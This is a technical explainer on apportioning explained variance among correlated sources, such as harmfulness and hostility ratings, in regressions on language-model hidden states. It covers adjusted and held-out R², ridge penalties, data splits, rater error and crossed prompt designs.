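# Apportioning explained variance among correlated sources inside neural networks

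## Explained variance, and why correlated sources have no separate shares

Apportioning explained variance means dividing the variation of a measured quantity among the sources that account for it. Psychologists, ecologists and economists have long done this with regression models, for instance to estimate how much of the difference in fertility between Swiss provinces is associated with schooling and how much with religion. Researchers now do the same for quantities inside language models, where the sources might include the topic of a text, its tone, the persona a prompt asks for, or the output of an earlier component. If the sources vary independently, there is a single answer. Usually they don't, and then part of the variation belongs to several sources jointly and to none of them separately. A method that divides all the explained variation among individual sources must split this joint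 part by some rule, and reasonable rules can give very different shares.

### Hidden states, sources and R²

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for each token, called the hidden state, which is often several thousand numbers long. Analysts sometimes pool these vectors across a whole prompt. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of prompts with human judgments of their harmfulness, averages the final-layer hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt into one vector of 4,096 numbers.

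A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, which are hard to reason about together, so analysts often reduce it to one. They pick a direction in the space of hidden states, such as one that separates true statements from false ones, and measure how far along it each hidden state lies. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical method. It subtracts the average hidden state, then takes the dot product with a vector of length one in the chosen direction (multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results). This gives one number per prompt, which can capture very little of the hidden state. Over nine tasks, the truth direction carried 7.51 percent of the hidden states' variance on average, and in one task less than half a percent. A good explanation of that number may therefore explain only a small part of the hidden state.

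Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. A source is any variable, or block of variables, to which an analyst wants to attribute some of a target's variance. Linear regression predicts the target as a weighted sum of the sources, with the weights (the coefficients) chosen to minimize the average squared error. The target's variance is then the sum of the variance of the predictions and the variance of the errors, which *Johnson indices in the context of linear regression with high-dimensional dependent inputs* (Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon, 2025) labels explained and residual. R² is the explained part as a fraction of the total. It ranges from 0, when the sources don't help a linear prediction, to 1, when they predict the target exactly.

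Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, fitted a regression of this kind to the hidden states of a small language model they trained on artificial sentences. They generated each sentence from a tree of 63 variables, so they could write every hidden state as a sum of one vector per variable, plus a residual. Nobody has a list of the variables behind real text, so the analyst has to propose the sources, which are nearly always correlated.

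### A running example with two sources

Take an invented case. Let h be a prompt's hidden state projected on one direction, x1 how harmful the request is, and x2 how hostile its wording is. Harm and hostility tend to go together, but a would-be poisoner can be polite and a request for a pancake recipe can be full of insults. To keep units out of the way, put all three on a standard scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Then suppose the following correlations, a correlation being a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two quantities follow a straight line:

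- h with x1: 0.6
- h with x2: 0.5
- x1 with x2: 0.6, which the formulas below write as ρ

These numbers are hypothetical, but real studies use the same design. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) studied eight open-weight models. They regressed positions along a direction for jealousy on scores for two psychological ingredients, how superior the rival is and how much the contest matters to the loser's self-image. They also included the day of the week as a placebo, which they expected to carry no weight.

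The coefficients β1 and β2 follow from the three correlations. On the standard scale, the correlation of h with x1 equals x1's own coefficient plus whatever x1 picks up from x2 by travelling with it, which is ρ times β2. The same holds the other way round:

0.6 = β1 + 0.6 × β2

0.5 = β2 + 0.6 × β1

Solving the two equations gives β1 = 0.469 and β2 = 0.219. Both are well below the raw correlations, because each raw correlation also includes some of the other source's contribution.

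### The mixed term

The prediction of h is β1x1 + β2x2. The variance of a sum is the variance of each part plus twice the covariance between them, and on the standard scale that comes to

explained variance = β1² + β2² + 2β1β2ρ

Since h has variance 1, this is also R². Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, starts from the same identity for any number of sources, with one mixed term for every pair. In the running example,

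R² = 0.220 + 0.048 + 0.123 = 0.391

Harm and hostility together explain 39 percent of the variance of h. The mixed term, 0.123, makes up nearly a third of that.

Now suppose the two sources are uncorrelated, but their correlations with h are still 0.6 and 0.5. The mixed term is then zero, the coefficients equal the raw correlations, and R² is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. Every sensible way of measuring x1's part gives 0.36. An analyst can square x1's correlation with h, square its coefficient, multiply the two, remove x1 from the regression and see how far R² drops, or add the sources one at a time in either order. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, lists these simple measures and notes that for uncorrelated sources they all add up to R². People who learned about explained variance from designed experiments, where the experimenter makes the sources independent, may never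 have seen these measures differ.

With ρ at 0.6, the explained variance has no unique division between the two sources, because the mixed term can't be assigned to either one alone. That term is zero if either coefficient or ρ is zero, so it requires both sources and a correlation between them. An analyst can split it equally, split it in proportion to the squared terms, or give all of it to whichever source seems more fundamental, but the regression provides no basis for choosing among these. When the coefficients have opposite signs and ρ is positive, the mixed term is negative, so the analyst has to divide a reduction in explained variance.

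The squared terms β1² and β2² can't be assigned wholly to x1 and x2, because the overlap between the sources affects them as well as the mixed term. If the analyst drops x1 from the regression, x2 partly stands in for it, and by Grömping's 2007 formulas the explained variance falls by β1²(1 − ρ²). When ρ is 0.6, that is only 64 percent of β1².

*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which an outcome is the sum of two perfectly correlated inputs. Removing either input leaves the prediction as good as before, so a measure based on removal gives both zero. A measure that averages over the orders in which the inputs can enter gives each of them half. Neither result is an error, and more data wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the exact formulas differ even without sampling noise.

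The mixed terms can be large in practice. Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon, who work at the French electricity company EDF, regressed the number of neutrons striking the wall of a reactor vessel on the power of 25 fuel assemblies. The squared coefficients accounted for only 75 percent of the variance. Much of the remaining quarter presumably comes from the mixed terms, since neighbouring assemblies have correlated power. Cagnetta and Acevedo find similar mixed terms inside networks when they break down the similarity between hidden states at two positions in a text. Some of the similarity comes from one variable that the network encodes at both positions, and some comes from pairs of different variables that are correlated.

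In the running example, reasonable methods attribute anywhere from 36 to 92 percent of the explained variance to harmfulness (x1). The low figure is what harmfulness adds once hostility is already in the regression, and the high figure is everything harmfulness can predict by itself. Two researchers could therefore report these different figures from the same data.

### What "how much is due to x1?" can mean

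Analysts can resolve part of the disagreement by saying what the number is for. The question "how much is due to x1?" can mean at least three different things, and each requires a different calculation.

One of these questions is how much better h can be predicted with x1 than without it. This matters to somebody who already has hostility scores for every prompt and is deciding whether to pay raters for harm scores as well. The answer is a difference between two values of R², and it is well defined however strongly the sources are correlated, once the analyst specifies which two models to compare. In 1968 the psychologist Richard Darlington used separate terms for the two extremes, as Grömping's 2015 review recounts. A source's "validity" is its raw correlation with the target, and its "usefulness" is what it adds to R² when all the other sources are already in the model. When sources are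 correlated, neither set of numbers will generally add up to R².

An analyst may instead want to divide up the observed variation, asking how much of the 0.391 goes to harm and how much to hostility. These shares do have to add up to the total, so the analyst must choose a convention for dividing the mixed term. The answer also depends on the collection of prompts as much as on the network. If the analyst gathered prompts with half the spread in harmfulness, x1's squared term would fall to a quarter of its former size, although the network would process any given prompt exactly as before. In a 1982 book on regression, Christopher Achen made a related distinction between a variable's importance for the spread of an outcome and its importance for the outcome's average level, which he measured as the raw coefficient times the variable's mean. Grömping reports that Achen thought the spread was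 not usually what people cared about. That may be too harsh for hidden states, where researchers often set out to explain variation between prompts, but it is a fair warning against using R² by habit.

The three correlations in the running example do not determine how h would change if somebody set x1 to a different value, because they fit more than one causal account. Suppose that harmful intentions make people write with more hostility, and that nothing else drives both. Raising harmfulness by one standard deviation then raises hostility by 0.6 on average, and h rises by 0.469 + 0.6 × 0.219 = 0.600. If hostility influences harmfulness instead, the same change in harmfulness leaves hostility unchanged, and h rises by 0.469.

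Grömping's 2007 article illustrates this with two causal diagrams that lead to the same regression on three sources. In one diagram, x1 drives the other two sources and the outcome. If its direct arrow to the outcome is deleted, its coefficient becomes zero, but x1 still affects the outcome through the other two sources, so a share of zero would be absurd. In the other diagram, x1 is only an effect of x2, and a share of zero looks right after the same deletion. Grömping adds that people who want R² divided often want to know where to intervene, and that an intervention may change the correlations among the sources as well as the source it targets. Shares computed from the old data can then mislead.

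A recent audit of image classifiers shows how much observational and causal answers can differ. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise skin cancers without ever showing it a certain microscope artifact. They then pasted the artifact into test images so that it coincided more and more often with melanoma, up to a correlation of 0.94. A linear probe, a simple model used to predict a concept from a layer, gave the artifact up to 12 percent of the total importance among the concepts, even though only the test set had changed and the network could not have learned to rely on the artifact. In a separate simulation, where they controlled how the images were generated, they established the ground truth through interventions, altering a concept and measuring how much of a layer's variance the change produced.

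The questions are easy to confuse. Shou and Guan look for the "internal causal weights" of the ingredients of jealousy, but they report regression coefficients. A regression on observed hidden states gives causal weights only under further assumptions, such as that no relevant source is missing. Shou and Guan also steer the models by adding and subtracting the directions for the two ingredients, and those experiments are much better evidence about causation.

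### One problem, many discoveries

Researchers in several fields worked on the problem of correlated sources separately and kept reinventing each other's methods. Grömping (2007) traces the history of one method, which averages a source's contribution over all orders of entry. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold included it in a statistics textbook in 1980. Henri Theil, an econometrician, and Chung applied the principle to information instead of variance in 1988. Chevan and Sutherland called it hierarchical partitioning in 1991, and it became popular in ecology. In psychology, it became part of Budescu's dominance analysis in 1993, and Lipovetsky and Conklin arrived at it again from game theory in 2001. Grömping (2015) found a second method that Fabbris (1980), Genizi (1993) and Johnson (2000) had each proposed. Cho and Joseph now match corresponding methods across regression, the sensitivity analysis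 of computer models and machine learning, and then propose a new measure. Grömping predicted in 2015 that researchers would never agree on a unique allocation for correlated sources.

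## Measuring how much a set of sources explains

Most methods for apportioning variance work with differences between R² values, so a small error in R² can become a large error in a source's share. In the running example, adding hostility to harmfulness raises R² from 0.360 to 0.391, a gain of 0.031. If the analyst overestimates the second R² by 0.03, the estimated gain roughly doubles. Errors of this size are easy to make when the target is a whole hidden state, or when a source is a text embedding with thousands of dimensions.

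### Choosing the target

The target can be a position along one direction, like h, a few selected components, or the whole vector, and the choice changes what a given R² means. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, represents each of several hundred roles as a vector and uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors vary most. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70 percent of the variance among roles. On ordinary chat responses, however, the components of this persona space explained only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the total variance in activations. An analyst who works with selected components should report how much of the total variance they explain, and should select them before running the regression, because picking the components that the sources predict best inflates R².

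For the whole vector, the usual approach comes from ecology, where the target is often a table of species counts at many sites. Legendre (2008), in *Studying beta diversity*, describes it under the name redundancy analysis. The analyst regresses every dimension on the same sources and then pools the results:

R² = (explained variance, summed over dimensions) / (total variance, summed over dimensions)

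In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) computed ratios of this kind for 14 language models, grouping hidden states by the next token and sorting those tokens into ten broad categories. Differences between categories accounted for 4 to 12 percent of the variance in 13 of the models and 28 percent in the remaining one. Differences between tokens within a category accounted for a further 4 to 13 percent. Most of the rest was variation among contexts that led to the same next token. So a whole-vector R² of 0.10 for a broad source such as topic needn't be a poor result.

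### Dimensions with large variance

The summed R² is an average of the separate dimensions' R² values, weighted by their variances, so a few dimensions with very large variance can determine the result. For example, if a hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, of which 4,095 have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 4,095, that one dimension accounts for half the total variance. If the sources explain 80 percent of its variance and 2 percent of every other dimension's, the summed R² is 0.41. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation first makes them all count equally, and R² falls to 0.02.

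Real models have such dimensions. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) split word representations into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class and a part for the combination of the two. It first divided each dimension by its standard deviation, because a few "rogue" dimensions would otherwise have dominated.

Standardising creates its own problems, because it gives a dimension that barely varies as much weight as any other and makes R² depend on the coordinate axes. Rotating the space of hidden states leaves the unstandardised R² unchanged but generally changes the standardised one. Neither version measures how much the rest of the network uses a dimension. It seems best to report both, and to look at the individual dimensions if the two values differ greatly.

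Both versions also ignore correlations among the dimensions of the target. Azen and Budescu (2006), in *Comparing Predictors in Multivariate Regression Models*, extended one method of ranking sources to measures that account for them. They found that a source that dominates another in separate regressions need not dominate it in the joint analysis, or vice versa.

### Why large blocks of predictors seem to explain more

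Some sources are large blocks, such as a 200-column embedding of a prompt's topic. Ordinary regression gives these blocks an unfair advantage over single ratings, because each extra column lets the fit match some of the noise.

Regressing a target on 200 predictors of pure noise across 500 prompts gives an expected R² of 0.40, although the predictors have nothing to do with the target. Subtracting the mean leaves the target's 500 values as a vector in a space of 499 dimensions. The predictors span 200 of those dimensions, and regression finds the part of the target that lies within their span. On average, this part has 200/499 of the target's squared length, and that fraction is the R². In general, the expected value is m/(n − 1) for m noise predictors and n samples. Using a target with thousands of dimensions doesn't remove the bias, because each target dimension has the same bias and averaging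 them only brings the result closer to 0.40.

The correction replaces sums of squares with unbiased estimates of variance. The total sum of squares has n − 1 degrees of freedom, because the mean uses up one. The residual sum of squares has n − m − 1, because the regression also estimates m coefficients. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom gives the unexplained fraction as (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − m − 1), and hence

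adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − m − 1)

For the noise predictors this is 1 − 0.599 × 499/299, which is zero, as it should be.

The bias matters most when sources have different numbers of columns. Suppose the analyst measures hostility with a 200-column embedding made up of the hostility score and 199 dimensions of noise. The true R² of the harm rating and the embedding together is still 0.391, but the expected unadjusted value on 500 prompts is about 0.64. The embedding seems to add 0.275 to the R² of the harm rating alone, about nine times the true increase.

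*Variation partitioning of species data matrices* (Peres-Neto, Legendre and colleagues, 2006) showed that ecologists routinely got biased results because they used unadjusted R² to divide the variation in species tables between sources such as environment and location. According to Legendre, the paper's simulations showed that adjusted R² gives unbiased estimates in redundancy analysis, at least for normally distributed data and suitably transformed species counts. The paper also gives a test for whether two fractions of variation differ. The documentation for the vegan statistics package, *Partition the Variation of Community Matrix*, now describes adjusted R² as the only unbiased method, and the package prints the raw values alongside the adjusted ones.

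To calculate shares, the analyst should adjust the R² of each complete regression and then subtract, because, as Legendre notes, the adjustment formula doesn't apply directly to a regression that holds other sources constant. Since the unadjusted R² is biased, no method whose shares add up to it can give unbiased shares, as Wallard (2015) points out in *Using Explained Variance Allocation to analyse Importance of Predictors*. Adjusted values can be negative. Legendre interprets these as zero, which is sensible for a single result, but anyone averaging over many dimensions or layers should keep the negative values, because setting them to zero first raises the average.

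Houghton and colleagues removed the noise differently. They split the observations into two halves, estimated each component's vectors separately in each half, and used the dot product of the two estimates instead of the squared length of one. Noise inflates a squared length, but the noise in the two halves is independent, so its contribution to the dot product averages to zero.

### Ridge regression and separate penalties

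Adjusted R² stops working when there are as many predictors as samples, because ordinary regression can then fit the data perfectly. *Devil in the details*, an article on regression in ecology, says that the formula is valid only for ordinary least squares. Embeddings with thousands of columns usually need ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty shrinks the coefficients and keeps the fit stable when predictors are numerous or highly correlated.

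Using one ridge penalty for all sources puts blocks with few columns at a disadvantage. On 500 prompts with λ = 500, ridge regression halves the coefficient of a single standardised rating. If the same rating is copied into 1,000 identical columns, the combined coefficient shrinks by just 0.1 percent, because each column needs only a thousandth of the coefficient and the sum of squared coefficients is tiny. The information is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of columns. *Neural encoding of linguistic features during natural sentence reading* lists differences in units, correlation, sparsity and predictive power as further reasons to give blocks different penalties.

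Banded ridge regression gives each block its own. Much of the experience with it comes from neuroscience, where researchers predict brain activity from features of films or texts. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) has a compact recipe:

1. Divide the data into five folds, and hold one out at a time.
2. Standardise each block using only the means and standard deviations of the training folds.
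3. Choose a penalty for each block from 18 candidates, spaced by powers of ten from 0.1 to 10^16. For two blocks that means 324 pairs, which the researchers compared by cross-validation within the training folds.
4. Refit with the best pair and predict the held-out fold.

Banded ridge regression needs no special software, because dividing each block by the square root of its penalty and then running ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives the same predictions. In a grid search, the number of penalty combinations grows exponentially with the number of blocks. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, consider this impractical beyond three or four blocks and use random search or gradient descent instead.

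Their simulations also show that when blocks overlap, banded ridge tends to keep the better predictor and shrink the redundant one almost to zero. If two blocks are identical, the split between them can depend on details such as where the search started. The coefficients of one joint fit are therefore a poor guide to how the shared variance should be divided. It is safer to refit the regression for each set of sources, choosing the penalties afresh each time, and compare the R² values.

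### Held-out R²

A penalised regression needs a score on data that the analyst didn't use to fit it. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, define this score as a comparison with a model that ignores the sources and always predicts the training mean:

held-out R² = 1 − (squared error of the regression) / (squared error of the training mean)

With several folds, the analyst can pool the squared errors from all of them before forming the ratio, or calculate an R² in each fold and average the results. Pooling is usually better when folds are small, because a fold with little variance can produce an extreme ratio.

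Unlike R² on the training data, held-out R² can be negative, and it can fall when the analyst adds a source. The added source's coefficients increase estimation error, which can outweigh a small amount of real information. The figures below are the expected results for the earlier example, with 500 training prompts and normally distributed data.

| | Harm rating alone | Harm rating and 200-column hostility embedding |
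|---|---|---|
| True R² | 0.360 | 0.391 |
| R² on the training data | 0.361 | 0.636 |
| Adjusted R² | 0.360 | 0.391 |
| Held-out R², ordinary regression | 0.359 | −0.022 |

The embedding contains information about h, yet adding it makes predictions slightly worse than the training mean. A good penalty would prevent most of this damage, but not always all of it. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, predicted brain scans of people reading short passages. Even with banded ridge, a regression on sentence length and sentence position scored higher than one that also included the hidden states of an untrained language model. A drop in held-out R² after adding a source is therefore often a sign of overfitting, which the analyst should rule out before interpreting the drop in any deeper way.

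At each point in the brain, Feghhi and colleagues took the best score among the full regression and its smaller versions. This prevents a useless source from lowering the total. However, the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, so it would be better to choose the version on separate validation data.

Adjusted and held-out R² also measure slightly different things. Adjusted R² estimates how much the sources would explain if the analyst knew the best coefficients, while held-out R² measures how well coefficients fitted to a given amount of data predict new data. More training data raises held-out R² but barely changes the expected value of adjusted R². The analyst can compute shares from either, as long as they don't mix the two. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) computes shares from the R² of held-out predictions and extends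 the method to ridge regression.

Some studies report the squared correlation between predictions and held-out values as if it were held-out R². The two are equal for ordinary regression on its own training data, but not elsewhere, because correlation ignores the scale and average level of the predictions. In the running example, the best possible predictions have a squared correlation of 0.391 with h. If a badly tuned regression doubles them all, the squared correlation stays at 0.391 but R² falls to zero. Reversing their sign instead also leaves the squared correlation unchanged, but R² becomes −1.17. Feghhi and colleagues chose R² because it can be interpreted as a fraction of variance, which a method based on differences requires.

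### Tokens from the same text

An analyst with 500 prompts of 100 tokens each has 50,000 hidden states but only 500 harm ratings. Neighbouring tokens share a topic, a style and most of their context, so their hidden states are similar for reasons unrelated to the sources. Both corrections fail if the analyst treats these hidden states as independent.

Adjusted R² can correct for too little bias when hidden states from the same prompt are similar. With 200 noise predictors that are constant within each prompt, and 50,000 hidden states from 500 prompts, the formula corrects for a bias of 0.004. If the hidden states within each prompt are nearly identical, the real bias is close to 0.40. For sources measured once per text, the simplest remedy is to average the hidden states in each text and use the number of texts as n.

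Held-out R² fails when a random split puts tokens from one text in both the training and test sets, because the regression can then learn to recognise the text. Feghhi and colleagues built predictors that contained no information about language, only which passage a brain scan belonged to and which scans were close in time. With random splits, these predictors outperformed GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The choice of split also reversed the ranking of the model's layers. Early and late layers scored best with random splits, while middle layers scored best when passages were kept whole. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in another.

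Brain scans are especially prone to this because the signal changes slowly. For hidden states, the effect is sometimes small. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models read long random sequences from processes with unobservable states, then used the models' hidden states to predict the ideal probabilities of the unobservable ones. This reverses the usual direction of the regression, but the problem with splits is the same. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² was 0.986 with random splits and 0.976 when they tested on a different sequence. In one slowly changing process, though, it was 0.88 with random splits, 0.74 on a different sequence, and 0.64 when they trained on one stretch of a sequence and tested on the rest. Nobody can tell in advance how large the effect will be, so random token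 splits aren't worth the risk.

The data may need to be split by groups larger than a single text. Analysts often write several versions of a prompt from one template, and a regression can also fit patterns specific to the template. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by assigning each sentence skeleton to only one split, with 155 skeletons for training, 33 for development and 33 for the final test.

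### Intervals and permutation tests

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for a share. The analyst draws 500 texts at random, with replacement, from the 500 available, keeping all the tokens of each text together. The analyst then refits every regression on this sample and recalculates the share, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the results.

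All the R² values used to compute a share must come from the same resample, because their errors largely cancel when subtracted. For the 0.031 that hostility adds to R², standard large-sample theory for normally distributed data gives an interval of roughly 0.007 to 0.054 on 500 independent prompts. Treating the two R² values as independent would make the interval about four times as wide. Even the correct interval is uncomfortably wide for a source that appears to account for 8 percent of the explained variance.

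Resampling texts causes two problems when blocks are large. A resample contains several copies of some texts, and if copies land on both sides of a split, held-out R² is too high, so the analyst should assign folds by original text. A resample of 500 texts also contains only about 316 different ones, so large regressions overfit more than they did on the real data, and the interval can shift away from the original estimate. Keeping the fitted regressions and resampling only the texts' held-out errors takes less computation and avoids both problems, but it leaves out the uncertainty from training. Hawinkel and colleagues derive a standard error that includes more of this uncertainty, but only for a single R², not for a difference between two.

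A permutation test checks only whether a source explains anything at all. The analyst shuffles the source's values among the texts many times and counts how often the shuffled version explains as much variance as the real one. Shuffling among tokens would repeat the mistake of treating tokens as independent. A test of what a source adds to others should also preserve its correlation with them, which simple shuffling destroys. Legendre recommends permuting regression residuals for such tests. The part that sources explain jointly cannot be tested this way, because it is calculated by subtraction and no single regression estimates it.

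Beating a shuffled baseline can be weak evidence, especially if the analyst derived the sources from the hidden states. Abrahao found that clusters of tokens were hundreds of times better separated than shuffled clusters by some measures. But random points with the same covariance as the real data, and no linguistic structure, reproduced nearly all of the effect. The real separation was only 1.1 to 1.75 times that of the random points. This comparison is deliberately strict, because the random points inherit some of the structure in question.

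### Measurement error in the sources

A model's hidden state for a given text can be computed exactly, but ratings of harm or hostility come from people or other models and contain errors. These errors lower R² and also shift explained variance from a badly measured source to any correlated source that is measured better.

Suppose half the variance of the harm ratings is random error, so their reliability, the fraction of variance that reflects true harmfulness, is 0.5. The error multiplies each of the ratings' correlations by the square root of the reliability, or 0.707. Their correlations with h and with hostility both fall from 0.6 to 0.424, even though the network and the hostility scores have not changed.

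| | Harm measured perfectly | Harm measured with reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| R² of both sources | 0.391 | 0.305 |
| Coefficient of harm | 0.469 | 0.259 |
| Coefficient of hostility | 0.219 | 0.390 |
| What harm adds to hostility | 0.141 | 0.055 |
| What hostility adds to harm | 0.031 | 0.125 |

Hostility now has the larger coefficient and adds four times as much to R² as before. The noisy rating captures only part of true harmfulness, and hostility captures some of the rest because it is correlated with harmfulness.

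An analysis can even credit a source with variance that has nothing to do with it. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 days on which hot weather drove both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link between sales and deaths. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, a significant link remained in 92 percent of 10,000 simulations. More data made such errors more common, because the leftover correlation is easier to detect in a large sample.

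Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that false positives were most common at moderate reliability, which would suggest that a moderately reliable measure might be worse than a very unreliable one. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this to an assumption that both predictors were equally unreliable. If only the control variable contains error, measuring it better always reduces the spurious association. For someone analyzing hidden states, this means improving the worst-measured source first, most obviously by averaging several raters. By the standard formula, the average of six independent ratings with a reliability of 0.4 each has a reliability of 0.8.

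Language models now supply many such ratings, and their errors are often not random. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that errors related to the study's other variables can bias results in any direction and even reverse their sign. For example, if a model rated rude requests as more harmful, its harm score would partly measure hostility. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) notes that bias can remain even when more than 90 percent of labels are correct. Its method corrects for this by combining at least three imperfect labels for each item.

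If the errors are random and the analyst knows the reliabilities, dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the relevant reliability recovers the original correlation. In the example, 0.424/0.707 gives 0.6 for both of the harm rating's correlations, and the shares can then be calculated from the corrected correlations. A simulation method called SIMEX adds more noise to the ratings, measures how the results change, and extrapolates back to zero noise. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of interview quality that used ratings by language models, applied SIMEX and found that its most important predictor remained the most important, while some others lost statistical significance. SIMEX also needs a reliability estimate, so at least some of the texts need more than one rating.

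## Building prompts so that the sources do not overlap

If harmful prompts also tend to be hostile, harm and hostility will be correlated even when both are rated perfectly. An analyst who writes the prompts can often remove this correlation, for example by writing as many polite requests for poison as rude ones. The mixed term is then zero, so the analyst needs no convention for dividing it.

### Crossed designs

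A crossed design combines every level of one source with every level of the other, in equal numbers. To keep things simple, suppose that harm and hostility in the running example take only the values −1 and +1. With a correlation of 0.6, and each value equally common, 500 prompts from ordinary use would look like this:

| | Polite | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless | 200 | 50 |

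A crossed design would have 125 prompts in each cell.

Harm contributes 0.469 or −0.469 to the prediction of h, and hostility contributes 0.219 or −0.219. The product of these contributions is 0.103 when they have the same sign and −0.103 when their signs differ. The signs match in 400 of the ordinary prompts and differ in 100, so the product averages 0.062, and twice that is the mixed term of 0.123. In the crossed design, the signs match in 250 prompts and differ in 250, so the product averages zero and the mixed term is zero.

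The same cancellation works for any number of levels and for whole hidden states. Houghton and colleagues use it to split word representations, and the steps carry over directly to harm and hostility. Write m(i, j) for the mean hidden state of the prompts at level i of harm and level j of hostility, and split it into four parts:

m(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + g(i, j)

Here μ is the mean of all the cells. The main effect of harm, a(i), is the average of row i minus μ, and the main effect of hostility, b(j), is the average of column j minus μ. The interaction, g(i, j), is what remains of the cell's value after subtracting μ, a(i) and b(j). The a's therefore sum to zero, as do the b's, and the g's sum to zero within every row and every column.

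The squared distance of a cell from μ contains the squares of a, b and g, plus twice each of their products. Summed over all the cells, the products vanish. Each a(i) meets each b(j) equally often, so the sum of a(i)·b(j) is the sum of the a's times the sum of the b's, which is zero times zero. The products of a and g cancel within each row, and those of b and g within each column. Adding the variation of single prompts around their cell means gives

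total sum of squares = harm + hostility + interaction + variation within cells

Equal numbers of prompts are sufficient for the products to cancel, but not necessary. The products also cancel if 30 percent of the prompts at every level of harm are hostile, provided the analyst weights the means by the number of prompts.

In the running example, the crossed design changes the variance of h as well as how it is divided. If the coefficients and the residual stay the same, the variance is 0.220 (harm) + 0.048 (hostility) + 0.609 (residual) = 0.877. Harm accounts for 25 percent of it and hostility for 5 percent, and all the simple measures give these same figures. In the ordinary prompts, harm's share ranges from 14 to 36 percent and hostility's from 3 to 25 percent, depending on the method.

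Crossing also makes the coefficients more precise. Few ordinary prompts are harmful but not hostile, or hostile but not harmful, and an analyst needs such prompts to separate the two effects. When harm and hostility have a correlation of 0.6, the analyst needs 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56, times as many prompts to estimate a coefficient as precisely as in a crossed design.

Having raters score the finished prompts is worthwhile because a rewrite can change more than its author intended. For example, a threat may seem less harmful when phrased politely. If a correlation of 0.1 between the sources remains after the rewriting, the mixed term is about 0.02, which most analysts could accept.

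### Interactions

An interaction between sources is easy to confuse with a correlation between them, which depends only on which prompts are in the set. An interaction is a property of the network's response, for instance that hostility moves h only when the request is also harmful. Crossing the sources removes the correlation and gives the interaction its own sum of squares, which is attributed to the combination rather than to either source alone.

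Interactions can be very large. In *Shared relations, specific choices*, Shu (2026) gave three small language models pairs of facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", followed by a question about one of the two. Each name could have either colour, which makes four balanced combinations. In the middle layers, the interaction between the two colours made up 49 percent of the variation among the four combinations in GPT-2 Small, 82 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 65 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. In a comparable test of grammatical agreement between subject and verb, the interaction stayed below 10 percent.

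A large interaction is sometimes a hint that the analyst chose the wrong sources, and not necessarily a sign that the network does something complicated. With two colours, the interaction is whether the colours match. If the analyst had named the sources "Lina's colour" and "whether the colours match", the 82 percent attributed to the interaction would have been a main effect, and Niko's colour would have become the interaction.

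The interaction's share of the variance also depends on the scale of the target. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) crossed facts with the tasks used to elicit them, and analysed the log-probability of the correct answer instead of a hidden state. The interaction accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variance early in training and 21 to 23 percent in the post-trained models. On unnormalised probabilities, the figure for the final model was 41 percent. Effects that add on a logarithmic scale multiply on the original one, so anyone reporting an interaction should state the scale.

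Sampling noise inflates interactions more than main effects, because a main effect averages over many cells and an interaction doesn't. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) calculates that, in a table of languages and emotions, noise adds more to the interaction than to the main effect of emotion, by a factor equal to the number of languages minus one. With five languages, it adds four times as much.

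When the interaction is small, a single vector per level summarises a source well. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, include a small interaction in their precise definition of "task vectors". They trained small transformers on sequences such as rolls of loaded dice. Their definition requires that, in a long enough sequence, the hidden state is close to the sum of a global mean, a vector for the task and a vector for the current token, with negligible interaction between task and token.

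### Nouns, verbs and the words that can be both

An analyst can sometimes build a crossed table out of natural text. Houghton and colleagues took 78 English words, such as "walk", that each occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb in a collection of annotated sentences. They averaged each word's hidden states separately for its noun and verb uses, then weighted all 156 averages equally, regardless of how many uses went into each. They did the same with 49 nouns that served as both subjects and objects.

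The table shows the shares in the last layer of six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. These shares leave out variation among the contexts in which a word appears.

| | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66 to 85% | 83 to 90% |
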